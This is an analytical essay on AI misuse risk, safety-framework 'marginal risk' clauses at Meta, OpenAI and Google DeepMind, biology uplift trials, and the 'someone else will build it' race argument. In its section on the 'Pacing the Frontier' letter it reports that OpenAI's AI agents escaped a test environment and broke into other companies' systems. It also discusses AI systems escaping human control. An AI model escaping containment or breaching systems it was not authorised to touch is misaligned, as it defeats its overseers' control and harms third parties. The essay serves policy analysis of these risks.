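The pool is saturated, meaning it has so many attackers that an attack is almost certain with or without any one of them. The first arrest lowers the chance of an attack by less than one in two million. Arresting half the attackers lowers it by less than one percentage point. The police would have to arrest 931 people to bring the chance of an attack down to 50%.

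The last two rows are almost the same because, when each person's chance of success is small, the result depends on the number of people multiplied by that chance. Reducing either by the same factor therefore has about the same effect. But finding and arresting 990 unknown people is close to impossible, whereas a change that makes the attack a hundred times harder affects all 1,000 at once. Even that leaves a 63% chance of at least one attack over ten years.

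Saturation also depends on the outcome. Halving the number of attackers would cut the average number of ruined cities from ten a year to five if each attack destroyed one city, but it would do almost nothing to prevent the end of civilisation if one attack were enough to cause it.

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from technologies like easy nukes by only 5% or 10%. He is uncertain how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, and thinks the number is about equally likely to fall within any factor of ten over a wide range. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the number required lies between the residual's old size and its new one. A factor of two is about three tenths of a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale, so the reduction is about 10% if the uncertainty covers three factors of ten and about 5% if it covers six.

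Deterrence is also limited because it works best on the people who were least likely to attack. Suppose ten of the 1,000 are determined, each with a 50% chance of attacking, and the other 990 would give up if they expected punishment. Deterring all 990 still leaves a 99.9% chance of at least one attack. Bostrom concludes that, for a sufficiently destructive technology, deterrence would be inadequate even if every attacker were certain to be caught.

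Stopping one person reduces the risk more when few people have the means. If only ten people do, and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, stopping one of them lowers the total risk from 9.6% to 8.6%, a reduction of nearly that person's full 1%. Bostrom accepts that the pool could be this small early in the life of a dangerous technology, when perhaps only specialists in one type of laboratory could use it. Closer screening of applicants to those laboratories could then substantially reduce the risk for a few years, giving others time to prepare more lasting defences.

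Some experts think the people who could use AI to cause biological harm are still a small pool like this one. Filippa Lentzos, a security scholar at King's College London quoted in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, says that when trained researchers use AI to work on pathogens, it amplifies expertise they already have. Digi24, relaying a report from The Guardian, says that in September 2026 the AI company Anthropic described five cases in which researchers tried to use its Claude models for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments, so the cases don't show that anyone was planning an attack. Researchers like these usually have employers and funders, which makes them much easier to screen than people working on their own.

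### When several suppliers offer the same thing

Suppose that each of the 1,000 would-be attackers has a 0.01% chance of success each year without a certain kind of AI model and a 1% chance with one. If only one company offers such a model and withdraws it, the yearly chance of at least one successful attack falls from 99.996% to 9.5%. If five companies offer equivalent models and one withdraws its model, its users can switch to the other four and the risk doesn't change. Even if a tenth of the attackers gave up instead of switching, the chance would still be 99.99%.

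The same applies to safeguards. If four companies' models refuse dangerous requests, this does little good if a fifth model is just as capable and answers them. But models are rarely equivalent in ability, price and the skill needed to run them, so withdrawing one usually has some effect. The size of the effect depends mainly on how good the next best model is.

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model, but a developer that publishes its weights permanently gives up these options. Stopping that developer afterwards would not end access to the model, because copies can stay on private machines.

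*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that open models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months on AISI's cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI also found that the open models' safeguards barely hindered its tests.

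AISI says this estimate applies only to cyber capabilities. Its staff did not try hard to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI regards the results on them as weaker evidence because there were few networks. AISI also says the estimate doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the unusually large advances that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. A later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart suggests that at least one open model had not matched them. The Decoder reports that the open-weight Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but remained far behind the leading American models.

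Withdrawing a closed model may therefore delay a would-be attacker by some months, until an open model catches up. In the example above, a six-month delay would prevent about five attacks on average, even though an attack would become almost certain once the delay ended. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare.

Physical materials may be easier to control than models, since nobody can download them. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored providers make DNA to order, instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes it. The United States has recently imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a headline from the journal Science that Homeland Security Newswire lists. Screening customers does not require the authorities to know in advance who the attackers are. But it too can fail if a customer whom one provider turns away can order from another that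 doesn't check. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the research organisation RAND argues that no single safeguard is enough and recommends combining access limits and materials screening with detection, deterrence and response.

### Whether access to a model is enough

The calculations so far assume that a model gives each attacker a real chance of success. Whether it does is a shared unknown, like whether alignment is hard. Suppose there is a 90% chance that current models are not good enough for anyone to succeed, and a 10% chance that they give each of the 1,000 people a 10% chance of success. Each person's average chance is still 1%, but the chance of an attack is now about 0.1 instead of 0.99996. It is then more important to find out whether the models are good enough than to count the people who might use them.

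The best evidence on this for biology comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who judged their results did not know which group they were in.

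Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did get further on most of the intermediate steps. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

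This result surprised people because the models had done so well in written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in the trial could use o3, and no safety classifiers blocked their questions to the models, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

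So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They also supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so completing the core tasks did not show that a participant could carry out the whole project alone.

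The models are also old. Participants began in June 2025 with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and had access to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks, and suggests that the models' mistakes caused some of the failures. One task required a choice that people could make on a computer before starting the practical work. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 31 used a combination or a method that could not have worked. Of the other 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. The people who chose correctly may also have been more able, so this figure doesn't show how the rest would have done with better advice. But Rodriguez and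 colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and they expect that future trials could find a larger effect.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also warn against relying on misusers' inexperience as protection, because they think the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of computer-based tasks.

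As of November 2026, there appears to be no published laboratory trial using 2026 models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a planning exercise that the AI company Reflection ran before releasing its Beam model. Novices had five hours to write a laboratory plan with the help of either Beam or Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help towards a biological weapon. This is weak evidence, because the sample was small, one result was an extreme outlier and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. The exercise also compared the two models with each other, so it provides little evidence of what either one adds to an internet search.

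Forecasters have tried to connect laboratory results like these with the risk of a disaster. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting. Before the trial's results came out, the median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 (at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage) at 0.3%. After learning the results, those who answered again lowered it to 0.2%. They expected a repeat of the trial to find a 7% success rate with 2026 models and 11% in 2030.

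These forecasts are guesses about a rare event, and they include laboratory accidents as well as attacks. But a yearly risk of 0.2% is far from saturation. If it is roughly right, halving the number of people able to carry out a biological attack would nearly halve the part of the risk that comes from attacks. When Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine that half of the novices could complete the core tasks, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose only to 1.3%. Most of them evidently think that few people would attempt such an attack, or that many other obstacles would remain.

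## Safety rules that compare a model with what others have released

If attackers can already get a dangerous capability from one company's model, a second company may argue that releasing an equally capable model does no further harm. Several leading AI developers include versions of this argument in their safety frameworks, the published policies that list which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The argument is about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what is already possible with other available models and tools. A company that uses this argument applies the but-for test in advance by asking whether the harm could happen without its model.

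How much risk a model adds depends on what the company compares it with. A model that helps novices make a pathogen adds a lot of risk compared with a world without advanced AI, but it may add none compared with a world in which a rival released a similar model last month.

The comparison was already familiar from debates about open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed that anyone studying the danger of such a model should first establish what people could already do with closed models and older tools such as web search, and how well existing defences would cope, then count only the added risk against the open model. They reviewed earlier studies of misuse and concluded that the research was not yet good enough to show how large that added risk was. They proposed the comparison as a way to assess evidence, but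 about a year later companies were using similar comparisons to decide what to build and release.

### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

Meta made the comparison central to its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025. The framework listed catastrophic outcomes and, for each, "threat scenarios" that might be enough to cause it. A model reached the "critical" threshold if it would uniquely enable somebody to carry out one of these scenarios, and Meta promised to stop development if it could not mitigate the risk. The framework also covered only models more capable than the most advanced existing ones, so a model that only equalled its rivals could fall outside it.

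Critics asked what "uniquely" meant. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, the Center for AI Policy asked whether Meta's model would fall below the threshold if another model, or a small group of human experts, could also make the attack possible. The Center also objected that a model had to possess all the capabilities a threat required, so one that helped with a single important step would not count. Under the model of sufficient causes, however, help with that step is enough for an attacker who already has everything else.

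Meta replaced this framework in April 2026 with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The main test is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which means being a material factor in the outcome. A model uniquely enables the scenario only if it is "an essential controlling factor". Two equivalent models can both be material factors in the same attack, so a rival's release no longer gives Meta an obvious reason to put its own model below the threshold. Legal theorists made a similar change when they replaced the but-for test with one that several sufficient causes can all pass.

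Part of the critical threshold keeps the older phrase. That part covers a model whose deployment could uniquely enable a scenario if Meta cannot mitigate the risk in its planned deployment. Meta also relaxed the measures that apply when a model reaches a threshold, from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" for critical models and from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models. More models may count as dangerous under the new thresholds, but Meta can proceed with them if it validates safeguards that reduce the risk to a moderate level or lower.

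### OpenAI's two baselines

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI uses one comparison to decide which capabilities to track and another to decide how strong its safeguards must be.

OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It says that Meta's framework partly inspired these criteria. A risk is "net new" if nobody could currently bring about the outcome, at the same scale or cost or with the same type of attacker, using existing tools but no frontier AI. OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of this baseline. A model reaches its threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what those 2021 tools offered. Because the "net new" baseline excludes frontier AI, a rival's release of a dangerous model does not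 make a risk any less "net new".

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects to requiring all five criteria, because the framework then applies only to dangers that people have already named and can measure. This is a problem with the whole list more than with the comparison with what others have released.

Rivals matter at the next stage. Once a model crosses a threshold, a group of OpenAI leaders judges whether its safeguards are sufficient, and one of the things they consider is the baseline risk from other companies' models. A separate clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then make the adjustment only if it:

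- judges that the overall risk of severe harm will not meaningfully increase
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim

OpenAI announced the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. OpenAI presents the last condition as a way to prevent a race to the bottom, and the condition does stop two companies from each using the other to justify having the weaker safeguards.

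OpenAI may not keep this clause. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still used the existing framework to classify Astra as the company's first model with Critical cybersecurity capability. As of November 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement.

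### Google DeepMind's acceptance of risk

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses both a fixed baseline and a moving one. A model reaches a misuse threshold if it adds enough expected harm compared with a world without generative AI. But when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, Google DeepMind may consider what other public models can do and how well protected they are. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it regards the marginal risk from its own release as probably low. It may also protect a model's weights less strictly against theft if comparable public models have weaker security.

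In one of Google DeepMind's examples, the rival's safeguards are less effective than Google's own. But Google DeepMind does not require weaker safeguards before it takes a rival into account, and unlike OpenAI, it does not require a public acknowledgement. This leaves much to the company's discretion. According to the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 update is an improvement, but the company still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

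Google DeepMind considers other companies' models when it assesses safeguards against misuse, but not when it assesses safeguards against its own systems undermining human control. There is good reason for this difference. An attacker needs only one sufficiently capable model, so a second may be redundant, but each system that might escape control adds its own chance of disaster, even if a rival's system is equally dangerous. OpenAI's clause covers every tracked capability, including AI self-improvement, where it would be difficult to show that weaker safeguards had not increased the overall risk.

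### The case for comparing

Suppose a company has a new model that is good at finding security flaws, and a rival has already published an open-weight model that is just as good. If the company makes its model refuse all such work, attackers can download the rival's instead, so the refusals prevent no attacks. But a hospital's security team that can't run an open model loses a tool for finding flaws in its own software.

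Safeguards cost developers money too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. That may be worthwhile if the monitoring stops attacks, but it is harder to justify if the attackers use another model instead.

Rules based only on capability are also difficult to apply because many capabilities have both good and bad uses. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an attempt to account for this by testing whether a model could uniquely enable a threat scenario. A model that explains how viruses infect cells is useful to medical students and perhaps to terrorists, but textbooks already explain it, so a rule that ignored the textbooks would restrict the model for no benefit.

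Google DeepMind believes that its recommended security levels will be effective only if the entire field applies them, and will otherwise be of limited use to society.

The case for relaxing safety rules in response to a rival's release is strongest when the rival's model is as capable, as easy to use and impossible to recall. An open-weight model can meet all three conditions, though open models have tended to trail the best closed ones by some months. If the rival's model is closed, its developer could soon withdraw it or improve its safeguards, and a company that had relaxed its own rules would then be a source of the risk itself.

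### When two models excuse each other

Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe from misuse is 1%, and companies A and B have equivalent models. Releasing either model would raise the risk to 5%, and releasing both would raise it no further, because an attacker needs only one. B follows a rule against adding more than one percentage point to the risk, while A has no such rule.

If neither model has been released, the rule bars B from releasing its own, because that would add four percentage points to the risk. Once A releases its model, B's adds no risk, so the rule allows it. If A later adopts the same rule, it can point out that withdrawing its model would leave the risk at 5% because B's would still be available. Neither model uniquely enables the harm, even though the risk is five times what it was before either was available.

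If A and B both follow the rule and each is confident that the other is about to release, each may conclude that its own model will make no difference. Both then release their models, and the forecasts come true because the companies acted on them.

B's release can also increase future risk, even if it adds none today. Before the release, A could bring the risk back down to 1% by withdrawing its model. Afterwards, A's withdrawal would not reduce the risk, because B's model is a backup cause. Suppose there is a 30% chance that A will withdraw its model at the end of the year. B's release then adds 30% of four percentage points, or 1.2 points, to the expected risk in the following year. This would breach B's own limit if the rule covered that year. If A's model were open-weight, A could not withdraw it, so B's release would not add this risk.

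OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than the rival helps, but it sets no minimum margin. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 20%. The clause, read literally, would let OpenAI block only 21%, as long as it judged that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase. The least careful developer would then set the standard, and everyone else would be slightly above it.

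### When small increases add up

The baseline can also shift when no model is redundant. Suppose the yearly risk again starts at 1%, and each of ten successive releases makes attacks a little easier, adding half a percentage point. If every company compares its model with what was available the day before and applies a one-point limit, all ten releases pass and the yearly risk rises to 6%.

| Release | Yearly risk afterwards | Increase over the day before | Increase over the original 1% |
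|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Second | 2% | 0.5 points | 1 point |
| Third | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Tenth | 6% | 0.5 points | 5 points |

All ten releases pass the rule, but together they raise the risk of catastrophe from 1% to 6% a year. Over a decade, that raises the chance of at least one catastrophe from about 10% to 46%. The same thing would happen if one company made all ten releases.

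Google DeepMind partly guards against this within its own series of models. It gives a new version a full assessment if it finds a material improvement over the last version that had one. Small improvements can therefore add up until they trigger a new assessment, which might never happen if each version were compared only with the one just before it. This rule does not address increases spread across several companies.

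### Fixing the baseline

The simplest fix is to compare every model with what was available on the same date, or with the same set of tools. With a baseline of 1% and a one-point limit, the third release in the table fails. Companies A and B also get the same result whichever releases first, because each model adds four points to the baseline.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind use fixed baselines in their thresholds, but both let rivals' models affect what they do after a model crosses one. A company could recognise that its model is dangerous compared with a 2021 baseline and still accept weaker safeguards because others have them. To close this gap, it would have to use the fixed baseline when choosing safeguards too.

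Meta's current framework has a similar inconsistency. Its cyber scenarios compare costs with what would be feasible without frontier AI. But its definition of an uplift study, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people, allows the control group to use existing AI models. If those models are as good as the new one, the study will find no uplift, no matter how much the new model helps compared with having no AI.

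A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. While A's model remains available, the rule stops B from releasing an equivalent one, so B's users lose a product without any reduction in today's risk. The baseline also becomes harder to measure as it ages. Researchers can still ask one group to work without AI, but they cannot recreate the conditions of 2021, and people who have used AI for years may have learned things from it. Defences change too, so a company could be guarding against an attack that better vaccines or software repairs have stopped from working since the baseline date.

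### Counting models together and limiting the total

Another way to fix such a rule is to estimate the risk if none of the comparable models were available. By that measure, A's and B's models together add four points, and the ten releases together add five. Companies already do some of the necessary work. Meta evaluates comparable models from other developers, and OpenAI reviews public evidence about rivals' safeguards. But companies find out what an attacker might get from their own models by testing them with safeguards removed, which they usually cannot do with a rival's closed model.

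A group total also doesn't determine who should act. The Shapley value assigns two of the four points to A and two to B, so both would breach a one-point limit. If both withdraw, the risk returns to 1%. If only B follows the rule, it gives up its product and the risk stays at 5%. Counting their risk together therefore works best when the same rule binds everyone in the group.

The most direct fix is a ceiling on total risk. With a ceiling of 2% in the table's example, the first two releases reach the limit. A later company with a more useful model and better safeguards would have to wait until another company withdrew, unless a regulator had some other way to divide the permitted risk. And if one company ignores the ceiling and raises the risk to 5%, the total is over the limit whatever the others do. Forbidding all their releases would block even those that add no risk, but exempting those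 would bring back the marginal test and the excuse it gave B.

All these limits also require far more precise estimates than anyone can currently make. A risk of 1% a year means about one catastrophe a century, and 1.5% means about one every 67 years, so observing how often catastrophes happen would take too long to tell the two apart. In the survey of biology forecasters described earlier, changing a single assumption moved the median estimate by more than a one-point limit would allow.

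## The argument "if we don't build it, someone else will"

Rules about marginal risk can excuse a release because a similar model is already available. Developers make a broader argument of the same kind about systems that nobody has built yet. A company may accept that its next system could cause a catastrophe and still go on building it, because it expects another company or country to build one if it stops. The full argument has five premises:

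1. If we stop, another developer will build the system.
2. It will do so at about the same time.
3. Its system will be at least as dangerous as ours.
4. Our stopping will not change what the others do.
5. An act that leaves the outcome no better or worse is not wrong, or not worth forgoing.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that even if we stop, the world will face a system at least as dangerous as ours at about the same time. Premise 4 rules out indirect benefits of stopping, such as a rival slowing down because we did. Building our system therefore makes the outcome no worse, so by premise 5 building it is not wrong, or we have no good reason to stop.

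Premise 1 has to mean that the other developer takes our place. Suppose we and one rival are each building a system with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The rival will build its system whatever we do, and will finish it when we would finish ours. Premises 1 to 4 all seem true, yet our stopping lowers the total risk from 19% to 10%. Stopping makes no difference only if somebody then builds an extra system, if the systems would either all cause a catastrophe or all be safe, or if the first system to arrive determines the outcome and a rival's would arrive just after ours.

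Premise 4 also has to mean that our stopping won't make the others slower or more careful. It can't mean that they change nothing, because a company that builds an extra system when we leave has changed its plans.

### The argument at its strongest

Suppose five companies are within a few months of one another in AI development, use the same methods and are unaware of the same dangers. If one stops, the other four get its researchers, its investors' money and the chips it had ordered. One of them builds the dangerous system on nearly the same date as if the first company had continued. The company that stopped no longer has the revenue to pay for safety research, and it has less influence over governments and rivals.

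In these conditions, a developer who stops makes a sacrifice that protects nobody. Even someone who thought the system was unsafe and cared only about preventing a catastrophe would see no point in stopping.

### Which premise each objection denies

Most objections deny one of the five premises.

| Premise | Common objection |
|---|---|
| 1. Another developer will build it | Few organisations have the money, chips and skill, and governments could stop those that do |
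| 2. At about the same time | The next developer is months or years behind, and people could use that time |
| 3. Its system will be at least as dangerous | The next developer may be more careful, or may have better safety methods by then |
| 4. Stopping won't change what the others do | Rivals are racing partly because we are, and our stopping might persuade them or their governments |
| 5. Making no difference excuses the act | Nobody should help to cause a catastrophe, even if somebody else would have caused it anyway |

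Another objection is that the argument needs more than premises that are probably true. Suppose a company's system has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Suppose also that stopping has a 95% chance of changing nothing and a 5% chance of removing the danger. Stopping then cuts the risk of extinction by half a percentage point, which saves an expected 40 million lives in a world of eight billion people. Premise 5 doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to acts that make no difference. A defender would have to show that stopping might also make things worse, which is a different argument.

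### Three versions of the argument

People use "someone else will" to argue for three different conclusions. Each needs a different set of premises, though all three rely on premises 1, 2 and 4 in some form.

| Version | How dangerous the replacement must be | Needs premise 5? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The excuse: "it makes no difference" | At least as dangerous as ours | Yes | Nothing |
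| The duty: "better us than them" | More dangerous than ours | No | Our building must prevent or reduce the danger from the others |
| The trap: "we would all stop if the others did" | At least as dangerous as ours | No | The others must also prefer that everyone stops |

### The excuse

Elon Musk gave this version of the argument in June 2025, when he explained why he had stopped "dragging [his] feet" on AI and humanoid robots. He said he had realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He thought AI would probably be good for humanity, but said he would like to be alive to see it even if it wasn't. This is the weaker half of premise 5, which says that taking part is not worth giving up.

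Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote him in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also describe how an OpenAI researcher earning a six- or seven-figure salary might use the excuse twice. She may think that OpenAI would destroy the world without her if she resigned, and that Google would do it if OpenAI closed. The two claims need separate evidence, because a company can replace an employee much more easily than an industry can replace a leading company.

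Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this reasoning is the main motive at most AI companies, and put more weight on optimism and on people growing used to extreme risks. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that "If we don't do it, somebody else will" is one motive among several, including money and, for some people, a wish to see AI replace humanity (openparliament.ca). Krueger thinks the mistake is to believe that nobody can stop the race, so he denies premise 1. He argues that the race could not continue at anything like its current pace if nobody could get the huge numbers of chips and the energy that data centres need.

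### The duty

The argument for a duty to build first does not need premise 5, because it rests on the claim that building makes the outcome better and the ordinary idea that people should prevent a worse outcome when they can. It also requires the stronger form of premise 3, because if the replacement would be exactly as dangerous as our system, we have no duty to build ours first.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has defended this version while also calling for a slowdown. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or put it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". An Anthropic policy paper about 2028 likewise states that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must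 lead in AI development and deployment."

US officials make the point about China in terms of national power. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown after Amodei's September essay because he feared losing ground to China. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

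In these statements, how "dangerous" a system is can depend on who would command it. A Chinese system might be no more likely than an American one to escape human control, and still be worse in American eyes because of who would command it. But that difference matters only if somebody commands the system. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about risk, wrote in TIME in 2023 that "the winner may be advanced AI itself". If every such system were certain to kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, no developer would be safer than another and the duty would disappear. Amodei accepts something close to this, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

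The duty also depends on how likely the rival is to go ahead. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, works through an example with two countries. Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay, in March 2026, in a personal capacity. These are the risks as one of the countries sees them:

| What happens | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| We rush and the rival doesn't | 50% |
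| The rival rushes and builds it first | 60% |
| Neither rushes | 10% |

If the rival is certain to rush, and we can get there first at the same 50% risk, our rushing lowers the chance of extinction from 60% to 50%. If the rival would have held back, our rushing raises it from 10% to 50%. Rushing and holding back carry the same risk when there is an 80% chance that the rival will rush even if we hold back, because 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. Below 80%, a country that cares only about avoiding extinction should hold back, but one that also cares about who wins might still rush.

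Amodei makes a different case for Anthropic. He thinks it can make rivals more careful by example, in what he calls a "Race to the Top", and says he does not mean that it should build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When people accept jobs at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in it. On this view premise 4 is false, but this favours building, because the others would take less care without Anthropic. The argument depends on whether this effect outweighs the extra speed that Anthropic adds to the race. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also accelerates the field.

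### The trap and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Employees of the leading AI companies described the trap in a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

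thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces the text. The signatories fear that companies may soon automate AI research, and that the resulting systems could then improve faster than people can understand or control them. They write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They don't ask anyone to slow down yet. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for doing so.

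Some press reports stated the claim more strongly. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarised it as the view that no company or country can slow things down alone. But a company can resist pressure if it is willing to accept the consequences. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

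The signatories' comments copied in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) also differ on this. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", whereas Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Dylan Moore of OpenAI supported tools for pacing AI, but thought the United States should avoid slowing down while its competitors continue to advance.

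Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied that the companies "could just stop". The signatories could agree and still say that stopping alone would achieve little, so he needs a reason to reject one of the premises. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. That is a good objection to an American slowdown, but the signatories were asking for an international slowdown, so the harder question is whether China would join.

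The trap explains why people want an agreement, but it doesn't justify building the system until they get one. Anyone who signs the letter and goes back to work still needs the excuse, the duty or some other reason. Amodei relies on the duty. Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Jacob Coxon, who had also signed while at Anthropic, left the company and, on 8 September, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

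Axios calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by going ahead, whatever the other does, so each would break an agreement to stop if it could get away with it. But someone who sincerely says "we would stop if the others did" is describing a different game. In Carlsmith's example, a country whose rival holds back should hold back too, because rushing would raise the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%. He compares this to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each will chase a hare if he expects the others to leave. Players in a stag hunt mainly need assurance that the others will cooperate, while players in a prisoner's dilemma also need a way to punish cheating.

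### How the prediction can make itself true

Carlsmith warns that prophecies in a stag hunt "can be self-fulfilling". Suppose both countries see the risks as in the table and care only about avoiding extinction. If each thinks there is a 90% chance that the other will rush, both rush, and both predictions seem to have been right. If each puts the chance at 70%, both hold back. Their technology and aims are the same in both cases, and only their expectations differ.

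Each developer cites the others as its reason for building. Their racing shows how they behave when they expect one another to race. It is much weaker evidence of what the others would do if one stopped, so it does not prove premise 4.

In TIME, Grace compares AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks Bob might sprint too and would be less careful. Bob may be thinking the same about him. Grace also argues that talk of an arms race supports researchers' and investors' claim that they need to pursue their own interests. Which company wins may matter a lot to them but very little to everyone else.

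The philosopher Nir Eisikovits makes a related charge in Fast Company Middle East's *AI's dominance is not inevitable, according to a tech ethicist*, pointing out that AI companies profit when people think the technology is inevitable. He grants that the argument for keeping up with China and Russia in military AI has force, but thinks that accepting it completely makes people overlook the chance to agree on limits with those countries. He doesn't claim that believing AI is inevitable makes it so, though the belief could have that effect if it led people to neglect arms control.

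Yudkowsky and Soares question whether people who cite China as a reason to build AI are sincere. They recall that AI researchers didn't give this reason when OpenAI began, and argue that anyone who expected disaster whichever country won would at least propose a treaty. This is a fair test of sincerity, and the signatories of the 2026 letter partly pass it because they asked for international tools to slow AI down.

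If expectations keep the race going, better information about what others want could help end it. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, wrote in his comment on the letter that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the companies see that the rest also want to slow down. Earlier in 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI had used similar reasoning in an open letter about military uses of AI. They accused the US government of dividing the companies through "fear that the other will give in", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

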